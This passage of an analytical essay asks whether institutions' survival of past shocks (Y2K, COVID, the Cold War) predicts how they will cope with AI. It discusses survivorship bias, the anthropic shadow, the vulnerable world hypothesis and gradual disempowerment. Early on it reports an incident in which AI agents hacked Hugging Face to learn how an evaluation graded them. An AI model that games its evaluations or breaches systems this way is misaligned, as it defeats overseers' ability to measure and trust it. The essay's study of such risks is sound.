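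Their forecast also offers limited reassurance because it describes what they think is the median outcome, without probabilities. They give none because they think AI risk has no useful reference class from which to estimate them. A forecast that institutions will cope in the median case is compatible with a 5% chance that they won't, or a 40% chance, and people who run a central bank or an electricity grid need to know which.

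### A more confident version

In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that for the foreseeable future people will manage AI's risks as they managed those of every important technology before it, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements."

The article bases this conclusion on AI's long history. Alan Turing stressed the potential of algorithms in the 1930s, the mathematics of neural networks goes back to the 1940s, and researchers demonstrated machine learning in the 1950s. Recent progress came less from any fundamental breakthrough than from more data, faster processors and cheaper computing. The article also expresses doubt that AI will match the effect of electricity, which gave people lighting, refrigerators, radio and computers.

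ITIF acknowledges that if AI were unlike earlier technologies, the fact that they didn't cause widespread job losses or instability would be "much less reassuring". But a technology can have sudden effects even if the ideas behind it developed gradually, and institutions have to deal with what it can do when it arrives. Physicists worked towards nuclear fission over decades, and the atomic bomb still changed warfare within days.

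The article also judges past technologies by their net effect, which it calls overwhelmingly positive. That may be right, but it doesn't measure how well institutions held up, because an industrial revolution can leave a country much richer even if its government fell along the way.

### How the view changed in 2026

ITIF expects the familiar pattern to continue, but Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident about parts of it. They reviewed their predictions in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks like hacking. They now find it plausible that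 AI agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they want urgent action even though they aren't certain.

They also think that much of the original view has held up. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and people reacted fiercely. This fits the original expectation that problems will show up early enough for people to respond. The same month, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that cybersecurity experts also think established methods can largely control the risks. But the Hugging Face incident is a mixed precedent, because the warning came in time but resulted from a company's failure to take precautions that were already available.

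In the November restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on reform. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They consider institutions an important source of stability but argue that these "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose." For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they want to ask how testing could become faster too. They criticise people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed points to which technology must adapt.

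The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. The 2026 text says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". Both can be true, because the first is about controlling a tool and the second is about adapting to its effects. But if institutions have to change dramatically to keep doing their jobs, their past survival is mainly evidence that they can change, and much weaker evidence that they are already strong enough.

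### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to distinguish an institution's strength from its ability to organise a repair. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so from 1 January 2000 a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate someone's age or the interest on a loan. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting such code. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at several hundred billion dollars. When the date came, there were scattered errors but few serious failures.

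People have argued ever since about how much of that effort was necessary. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy did much less than the United States and also had few serious problems, and that many small businesses did little and were fine. Defenders reply that the places that did least often depended less on old, custom-written software, and that they benefited from corrections foreign suppliers had already made. Some minor failures may also have gone unreported because staff fixed them within days. An intermediate view is that banks and power companies had to repair their main systems in advance, while many other organisations could have waited to see what broke.

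Likelihood ratios show why the dispute is hard to settle. Suppose that unrepaired computers would have caused either severe failures or only minor ones. These figures are invented:

| Where New Year was quiet | Chance of this if the danger was severe | Chance of this if the danger was minor | Likelihood ratio in favour of "minor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country that repaired thoroughly | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
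| A country that did little | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| A country that did little but imported repaired software | 60% | 95% | 1.6 |

The lack of serious Y2K failures in the United States is almost no evidence about whether the danger was severe, since thorough repairs would have prevented them in any case. Countries that did little to prepare provide better evidence, but the more they benefited from repairs made by others, the weaker that evidence is.

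Both accounts weaken the year 2000 as evidence of robustness, because neither describes unprepared systems surviving a severe shock. Sceptics say the computers coped with a mild shock, while defenders say it would have been severe if people had not rebuilt many of the computers first. On the defenders' account, the episode does show an impressive capacity to mobilise, but under very favourable conditions. Everyone knew the date years in advance, the fault stayed the same while engineers worked on it, and organisations had strong reasons of their own to fix it.

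COVID-19 gave much less warning. In early March 2020, the author of *Always Account for Adaptation*, an essay on why forecasts of AI disaster may be too gloomy, expected Western countries to respond too little and hospitals to collapse. Most countries did respond, often aggressively, and most hospitals avoided the worst. The response was late, clumsy and expensive. The essay predicts that adaptation to AI will be similar, with much of the burden coming from the changes people make to protect themselves. It also argues that poor computer security is somewhat reassuring. Most people have taken few precautions because attacks have rarely hurt them much, so they could improve their security a lot fairly easily if the threat grew.

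The pandemic is a better precedent for an AI shock than the Y2K bug in some ways, because the threat spread and changed while people were responding to it. But it killed millions of people, and the countries that came through it had weeks or months of warning. *Always Account for Adaptation* warns that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in a few hands and very sudden. It says that strong forces will probably push against each of these conditions, but that the conditions tend to occur together and could reinforce one another.

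## The view that survivors give a misleading record

Critics of the argument from survival distrust cases like the year 2000 and the pandemic partly because people find them by looking for institutions that coped. Institutions that failed are easier to miss, because they have no staff left to publicize them and their archives may be lost. This is survivorship bias. A survivor's record doesn't show how badly the bias misleads, because that depends on how much the institutions differed at the start and how the observer came to pick that survivor.

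### Luck and strength can leave the same record

If 1,024 identical institutions each have a 50% chance of surviving any given shock, about 512 will survive the first shock, 256 the second, and one all ten. The last institution's officials may credit its perfect record to prudent leadership or a wise constitution, but its chance of surviving an eleventh shock is still 50%.

In a second hypothetical population, 100 institutions are strong and survive each shock with 95% probability, while the other 924 survive with 50% probability. After ten shocks, about 60 strong institutions and one weak one remain. Only a tenth of the original institutions were strong, but a survivor has a 98.5% chance of being strong and a 94% chance of surviving the next shock. In this population, unlike the first, surviving ten shocks is good evidence that an institution is strong rather than lucky.

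An observer usually doesn't know which population they are looking at, and a single survivor may not help much. If they pick an institution before the first shock and it survives all ten, they have good evidence that the institutions differ. This would happen 5.9% of the time in the mixed population and 0.1% of the time in the identical one, a likelihood ratio of about 61. But if they look for a survivor after the shocks, they will almost certainly find one in the mixed population and will find one 63% of the time in the identical population, so the ratio is only 1.6. People who cite the Bank of England or the US Supreme Court as examples of resilience have mostly chosen them after seeing that they survived.

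Counting the survivors would quickly distinguish the two populations, since about 61 institutions survive in one and about one survives in the other. But the count is of little use unless the observer also knows how many institutions there were at the start, which is why lists of failures are valuable.

Survivorship bias can also hide what causes failure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) credits the first description of the bias to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damaged aircraft in the Second World War. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains that people could examine only the damage on planes that had returned. Those holes showed where a plane could be hit and still fly back, and the undamaged places were the ones to worry about. Surviving banks could mislead a researcher in the same way. If many of them have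 been through heavy loan losses but few have lost most of their deposits in a day, such runs may be rare, or banks may seldom survive them.

### The anthropic shadow

A researcher can correct for ordinary survivorship bias by looking for the failures, but not if a failure would have left nobody to look. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could find in the record for this reason.

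Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warn that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years gives a false sense of security. They argue that this survival doesn't seem to rule out a cosmic event that typically sterilises each region of space every 10,000 years, because anyone able to think about the question would be on a planet that had escaped so far.

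Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put numbers on the effect. Let P be the chance that a huge volcanic eruption happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. People can exist afterwards in two ways. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is therefore

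PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this comes to 1/11. Survivors looking back would tend to find an eruption in one period out of 11, although the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity. They think the bias affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates come from traces left on Earth.

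Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that our own survival can't bias. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they infer, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years. A reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, claims that this inference is fundamentally mistaken because it needs catastrophes that also stop later planets from producing life, and many of the proposed ones wouldn't. Hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to seize existing planets than to wait ages at a place where a new one might form.

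### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk, because people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they couldn't easily have had different evidence.

In one of Thomas's examples, Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about small fish, because her net couldn't have held any. Extinction seems to hide past catastrophes in the same way. But if Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. Her net still couldn't have held one, so that limitation alone can't explain why her evidence was worthless in the first version.

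In another example, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack in 100 years. This tells him little about the diet, since he would presumably have found some centenarians who ate it even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, he would have good evidence for it. Similarly, an institution's survival is better evidence of its resilience if we picked the institution before the first shock than if we went looking for a survivor.

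To work out which version resembles humanity's position, Thomas uses a model called Supervolcano. One person lives on Earth in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to generation n, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He finds k eruptions in the geological record, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is

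[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

Only the last term, Q^k, reflects the danger of extinction. It doesn't contain P, so it multiplies the probability of the history by the same amount for every value of P and doesn't affect which values the history supports. The other terms are the formula for getting k heads in n coin tosses. So if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to k/n, the frequency he observed. Ćirković and colleagues give an equivalent formula when they extend their model to a series of disasters, and it leads to the same estimate.

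The 5.5-fold bias is real, but Thomas says an equal and opposite effect cancels it. The table applies his argument to the numbers from Ćirković and colleagues. Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. Q is 1/10, and he compares the hypotheses that P is 1/11 and that P is 1/2.

| Evidence | Its probability if P is 1/11 | Its probability if P is 1/2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 generations | 39% | 0.14% | 281 in favour of 1/11 |
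| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 10% | 39% | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Someone who takes survival for granted will see one eruption in 11 generations as a sign that eruptions are much more common than that. But survival would have been very unlikely if they were, and that evidence, in the first row, outweighs the evidence in the middle row. Thomas calls leaving out the first row a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. The combined ratio of 72 is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

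Thomas argues that Jack can count his own survival as evidence, even though Jack could never have observed anything else. He compares Jack with Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth, so her own survival doesn't limit what she could observe about Earth's history. She learns everything Jack knows about that history. The one thing he knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt. If Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, then so can Jack.

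The same reasoning applies to an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. From the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has lasted, they conclude that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They worried, though, that a species might need a very long time to develop people who can study their own past, so any such people would find a long safe period behind them. In the extreme case, the 200,000 years would be no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that the existence of such people is also evidence of low risk. Once that evidence is included, the record favours a risk of 1 in 100 million over one of about 1 in 14,000 by a million to one, the same ratio as before correcting for this selection effect.

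### What could bring the shadow back

Thomas's argument depends on the assumption that if Jill knows the chance of an eruption, her confidence that one will happen should equal that chance, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. He expects this assumption to be controversial. Theories of anthropic reasoning, which deal with what people can infer from their own existence, disagree about such cases.

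Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random pick from all the observers in their world. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, with equal probability, and you find that you are among the first billion. That is 1,000 times more probable if the total is a billion, so you should expect humanity to end fairly soon. This is the doomsday argument. Under a rival theory, the self-indication assumption, you should also start out 1,000 times more confident in the larger total, because it contains more people you could have been, and the two effects cancel.

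The two theories lead to different conclusions about doomsday but seem to lead to the same one about the anthropic shadow. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, works through an example with a single inhabited world and finds that survival is evidence of low risk under both theories. Thomas's conclusion may therefore hold even for people who reject his assumption.

Crisford argues in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that the anthropic shadow argument would work under two further assumptions: that there are a great many inhabited planets, and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planets' histories. Some planet would then have observers at that point no matter how common catastrophes were, so their existence would be no evidence about the risk. The first row of the table would disappear, leaving only the second. Crisford finds the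 comparison group far too arbitrary. It could consist of observers living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after their species acquired language, and he sees no reason to prefer either.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give another reason to distrust such a narrow group. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, they propose a new method that combines the probability that a particular person exists with the probability of selecting that person from a larger group. They argue that the choice of group doesn't affect the important conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. So far they have given intuitive arguments for this but no formal theory, which they leave for later, so the choice of comparison group remains unsettled.

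Jonas Moss, in a comment on Crisford's essay, defended the shadow more directly. He argued that people can only observe histories they survived, so they should take their survival as given when they calculate anything else. Crisford replied with a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and the player doesn't know which is which. A player who survives the first round and thinks this reveals nothing should be happy to switch guns for the second. But a player who always switches has to face the dangerous gun once, and so survives both rounds only about one time in 1,000, compared with about half the time for a player who keeps the same gun. Moss later withdrew the objection.

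The example is strong evidence about what to do, though Crisford admits that it doesn't settle every question about anthropic probability. Someone who ignored their own survival when choosing between a safe and a dangerous planet would make the same mistake as the player who switches.

### Most institutional failures leave witnesses

Most questions about institutions don't require settling this dispute. When a bank fails, its depositors are still there. When a state collapses, most of its people usually live on under another one, and neighbours write about what happened. Svolik could count 90 democratic breakdowns because each left people alive to record it. The anthropic shadow is therefore the wrong objection to the record of courts or banks.

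Ordinary survivorship bias still applies and can be severe. Wand suspects, for example, that many short-lived early states never entered the databases. Researchers can reduce this kind of bias by searching archives, digging up ruins and following every member of a group from the start, as Daepp and colleagues did with listed companies, but these methods could not reveal a past human extinction.

Some people think the shadow also covers disasters that kill many people without killing everyone. *nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed* applies the argument to any past threat that would have left the world's population much smaller, since fewer people would be around to notice. The effect exists if one counts observers across possible worlds, but it is small. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a war that would have killed a quarter of humanity. About 57% of the people alive afterwards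 across these worlds would find that there had been no war, or 67% if the war would have killed half of humanity. If the risk had been high, observers would still be very likely to find evidence of a war.

The anthropic shadow matters most for the claim that humanity will survive AI because it has survived every technology so far. If Thomas is right, critics can't dismiss that survival as a selection effect, but they can still say it is evidence about the wrong hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues bound the risk from nature, and Tegmark and Bostrom say their bound doesn't generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered germs. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the man-made risks, and they think we can usually learn little about those risks from statistics on deep history.

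### What the absence of nuclear war shows

The Cold War is a harder case, because some people believe that a nuclear war would have ended humanity. Kaufman (2013), in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, describes how this belief affects arguments about mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. The usual view is that the doctrine was terrifying but worked. Some people reply that if it had failed, nobody would be here to say so, and its apparent success is therefore not evidence that it worked.

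*we live in the luckiest timeline* applies similar reasoning to debates about AI, where people often cite nuclear treaties and laboratory safety rules as models. It treats these models as the best available, but argues that we can't tell how large the risk was from the fact that we survived, because the world would look the same whether humanity's odds of survival had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

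The world might look the same whether humanity's chance of survival had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion, but the two explanations would not be equally credible, because survival is ten billion times more probable under the first. Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, thinks people go wrong by confusing two questions. One is whether humanity survived, given that two people are discussing the Cold War, and the answer is certainly yes, however dangerous the period was. The relevant question is how dangerous the period was, given that humanity survived. Survival is evidence that it was less dangerous, because a safe Cold War was more likely to leave survivors. When Armstrong asked seven people at or around a conference whether survival was evidence of this, five gave the wrong answer.

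In Taylor's example, a cold war carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and the two are equally likely. The chance of survival is 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so survival is 90 times as likely if the risk is low. Observing survival therefore lowers the probability that the risk was high from 50% to about 1%.

That example compares very different risks, but most real disagreements are about smaller differences. The next table uses hypothetical annual risks of nuclear war and assumes that each stays constant over a 40-year Cold War.

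| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of none in 40 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 10% |
| 1% | 67% | 63% |
| 5% | 13% | 99% |

Forty years without a nuclear war is decent evidence against an annual risk of 5%. But such a run is only 1.4 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%, and a 1% annual risk would probably lead to a nuclear war within a century. The record by itself also doesn't show whether deterrence or simple caution kept the risk down.

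We also have good reason to doubt that selection explains the absence of nuclear war. A war could have stopped after a few explosions, and even a large one would probably have left many survivors. One commenter on *we live in the luckiest timeline* argued that none of the incidents it lists would have ended humanity. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that if the risk had been high and most nuclear wars were survivable, we should expect to find traces of past nuclear wars. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The anthropic shadow can't explain the absence of small nuclear wars, because plenty of people would have survived to record them.

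### What the near misses add

The record includes not just the years without war but also occasions when war seemed close. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, by the usual account, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo. In 1983, another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

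In a 2021 conversation with Ord, quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, the writer Julia Galef raised a puzzle about such cases. Taken one at a time, many of them seemed to Galef to have had about a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. But the chance of getting through ten cases like that would be 0.75^10, or less than 6%, which Galef took as a reason to doubt the estimates. Ord agreed that very large numbers suggest something has gone wrong, and added that little has been written on how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcome we know.

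*Nuclear war anthropics* asks why neither of them considered the anthropic explanation, which would predict estimates that look reasonable individually but too high in total. One answer is the missing small wars, and another is that the estimates could be too high. If each of the ten near misses had only a 2% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 82%, and survival favours this explanation over Galef's original estimates by about 15 to 1.

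Near misses can make the Cold War look more dangerous than a record without them would. The annual risk of nuclear war is roughly the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. An observer who knew only that 40 years had passed without a nuclear war could believe that the annual risk was 1 in 10,000. If they then learned of ten near misses in those years, they could keep that belief only if the average chance of a near miss leading to war was no more than 1 in 2,500. That might be true of a false alarm that officers dismissed within a minute, but it is hard to believe of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

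A near miss is therefore evidence both that something went wrong and that something else stopped it from becoming a disaster. The more near misses there were, the more often things went wrong, but the better the evidence that whatever stopped them was fairly reliable. Similarly, in the more general model that Ćirković and colleagues propose for natural disasters, people who find no disasters in their past learn nothing about how deadly such disasters are, but if they find several, they can conclude that a typical one probably isn't very deadly.

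Long lists of near misses are less informative than they look. *we live in the luckiest timeline* reproduces 42 nuclear close calls from Wikipedia, including the entire Korean War, a bomber crash in Greenland and a false alarm caused by the rising moon. Assigning each the same probability of leading to war would make no sense. The events also weren't independent, because governments made changes in response to them. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so later crises happened under somewhat different conditions.

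When judging an institution, why each near miss didn't lead to war matters more than how many near misses there were. If the Soviet navy's rules required several officers to agree before launching the torpedo, then Arkhipov's refusal is evidence of a working safeguard that would still exist with another officer on duty. If Petrov departed from what his superiors expected, the peaceful outcome in 1983 is better evidence about Petrov than about the Soviet warning system. An organisation that takes both outcomes as proof that its procedures are sound, without considering why war was avoided, will overestimate how well it would do with someone else on duty.

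## The view that AI removes what earlier survival depended on

Some people accept that institutions earned their good records but doubt that those records predict how well they will handle AI, because earlier survival also depended on conditions that the institutions didn't create. For example, the worst weapons were hard to build, no government could run without the cooperation of many people, and Petrov and Arkhipov could make a difference because the systems they worked in needed a person's agreement. If AI removes such conditions, an institution could fail even if it is as careful as before.

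### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, and Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" rather than crediting wise policy.

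The main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the physicists they shut out would have tried to guess why. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have started destroying cities. In the optimistic version, governments would have regained control through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

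The governments in the story are the ones that survived the real nuclear age, when treaties helped limit the number of nuclear states to nine. They succeeded partly because bomb material was scarce, and Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no comparable bottleneck.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the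 hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### How much the harmless draws count

One reply is that so many harmless inventions are evidence that ruinous ones are rare. RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, tests this with Laplace's rule. After n harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball (a ruinous invention) in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). The result depends heavily on what counts as a draw.

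| One draw | Past draws | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year in the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The result depends on the ratio of future to past inventing and hardly at all on the size of the unit, because counting in millions of dollars instead of billions would multiply n and m equally. If the next century holds almost ten times as many draws as the period since 1750, that period is a small sample.

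Laplace's rule gives no weight to the possibility that the urn has no black balls. One commenter, NunoSempere, objected that anyone who takes this possibility seriously will see the risk fall towards zero as harmless draws accumulate. After 250 harmless draws, someone who started with even odds between an urn with no black balls and one that follows Laplace's rule will be 99.6% sure that the urn has no black balls, and will put the risk over the next 100 draws at about 0.1%.

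However, that confidence comes from comparing an urn with no black balls, or ruinous inventions, to one in which they would probably be common. If one invention in 100 were ruinous, a run of 250 harmless ones would have only an 8% chance of happening, so the record is good evidence against a rate that high. If one in 1,000 were ruinous, the same run would have a 78% chance, and the likelihood ratio in favour of an urn with no black balls would be only 1.3. At that rate, the next 100 draws would still have almost a 10% chance of including a black ball. Harmless draws lower the estimated share of ruinous inventions, but they are much stronger evidence against a large share than a small one.

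They are weaker still if the black balls lie deeper in the urn, as RobertHarling suggests they might, since technologies tend to become more powerful over time. Ćirković criticizes the metaphor in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, arguing that luck is notoriously hard to prove and that inventors don't draw blindly, because each technology builds on others in ways that researchers can map. Researchers could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. This would help most with dangers that specialists can foresee, but AI developers have repeatedly found abilities in their models that they hadn't predicted.

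Technological progress also produces protective inventions, so the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that slowing it could delay them. A commenter replied that discovering a protection isn't the same as deploying it. Someone may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a protective one may have to work everywhere all the time. Institutions have to get vaccines or software repairs to everyone, so their speed could decide which kind of invention takes effect first.

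### Gradual disempowerment

A black ball would at least be noticeable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how institutions could stop serving people without any sudden disaster or any plot by AI systems. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
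3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of their influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet even their basic needs.

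The dependence on human labour matters most for the argument from survival, because every institution in the historical record had it. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

Businesses serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI may be able to do nearly all mental work, including the work people would have moved to. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions would then lose ground to competitors that don't. The change can start before the technology is ready, because companies and students have less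 reason to invest in skills they expect AI to make worthless.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. A state that collects its taxes from AI companies and polices its streets with machines would have fewer reasons to respond to its citizens.

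The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Because it taxes its citizens little, they tend to take less part in politics. It can also use its income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. These patterns support the prediction about taxes. But oil states have still needed human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what happens when a government can do without them too.

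Culture has had a similar safeguard. Communities that adopted the most harmful ideas tended to lose out to others, which limited the damage. That safeguard weakens if AI systems can create and spread an ideology regardless of what happens to the people who believe it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using healthy institutions to correct failing ones can create new problems. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve an economic problem by making people more dependent on the state at a time when it relies on them less.

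In a milder version of the scenario, elections continue, the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, while people have less and less say over any of it. By most ordinary measures, the institutions would be performing better than ever. As with the Roman Senate, a list of the crises they had survived would not show the loss of control.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but questions whether people would lose control of the economy. People own the capital, so they would receive the income from AI, and if AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax it. People would also remain the main consumers of culture. The author finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems honestly warned them that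 it was happening. Unless AI systems are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), the author thinks a small group is more likely to end up with most of the power. The author guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control. It is less reassuring about institutions, because a parliament that answers to a few dozen owners of AI companies has also stopped serving most citizens.

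*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone an honest AI adviser would help protect ordinary people only marginally, partly because individuals share the world with states and corporations that have their own goals.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. That is plausible as long as society keeps its capacity to respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In that case, the smaller disruptions would use up the resilience that society needs to withstand the critical event.

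Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that such scenarios leave out politics. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, and they show a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". But people interpret what is happening to them and act on it. For example, if enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička therefore thinks that events could reverse course or lead to serious conflict, and that the most consequential disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

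Resistance makes a quiet, steady decline less likely. But strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protest works partly because police officers may refuse to suppress it. People would have to resist early, while they still had this leverage, but at that stage the change may look mostly like better services and higher growth.

There is little direct evidence yet. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how real conversations with AI can distort a user's beliefs or judgments, but it distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and later with AI systems working alone.

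### Change faster than institutions can respond

The AI Futures Project expects there to be much less time for resistance or reform. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its main disagreement with the view of AI as a normal technology is that it expects AI systems to start improving themselves in a loop within two to ten years. It argues that even without a sudden jump, this improvement could be fast enough to be dangerous.

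The AI Futures Project also disputes that caution will slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor took hospitals' trouble with sepsis prediction as a sign that AI spreads slowly, but the project thinks the boldest users set the pace. While hospitals still lacked a good sepsis tool, 76% of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures, from 2025 or earlier, count anyone who uses AI at all and don't measure how much they rely on it. But they suggest that staff can change how an institution works before its managers decide anything.

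The reply compares people who dismiss speculative AI risks with the "base-raters" of early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen's name for people who doubted the worst COVID-19 forecasts because most of the world, most of the time, changes slowly. "Growthers" looked at the rate of spread and expected a pandemic. They were right that time, though the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

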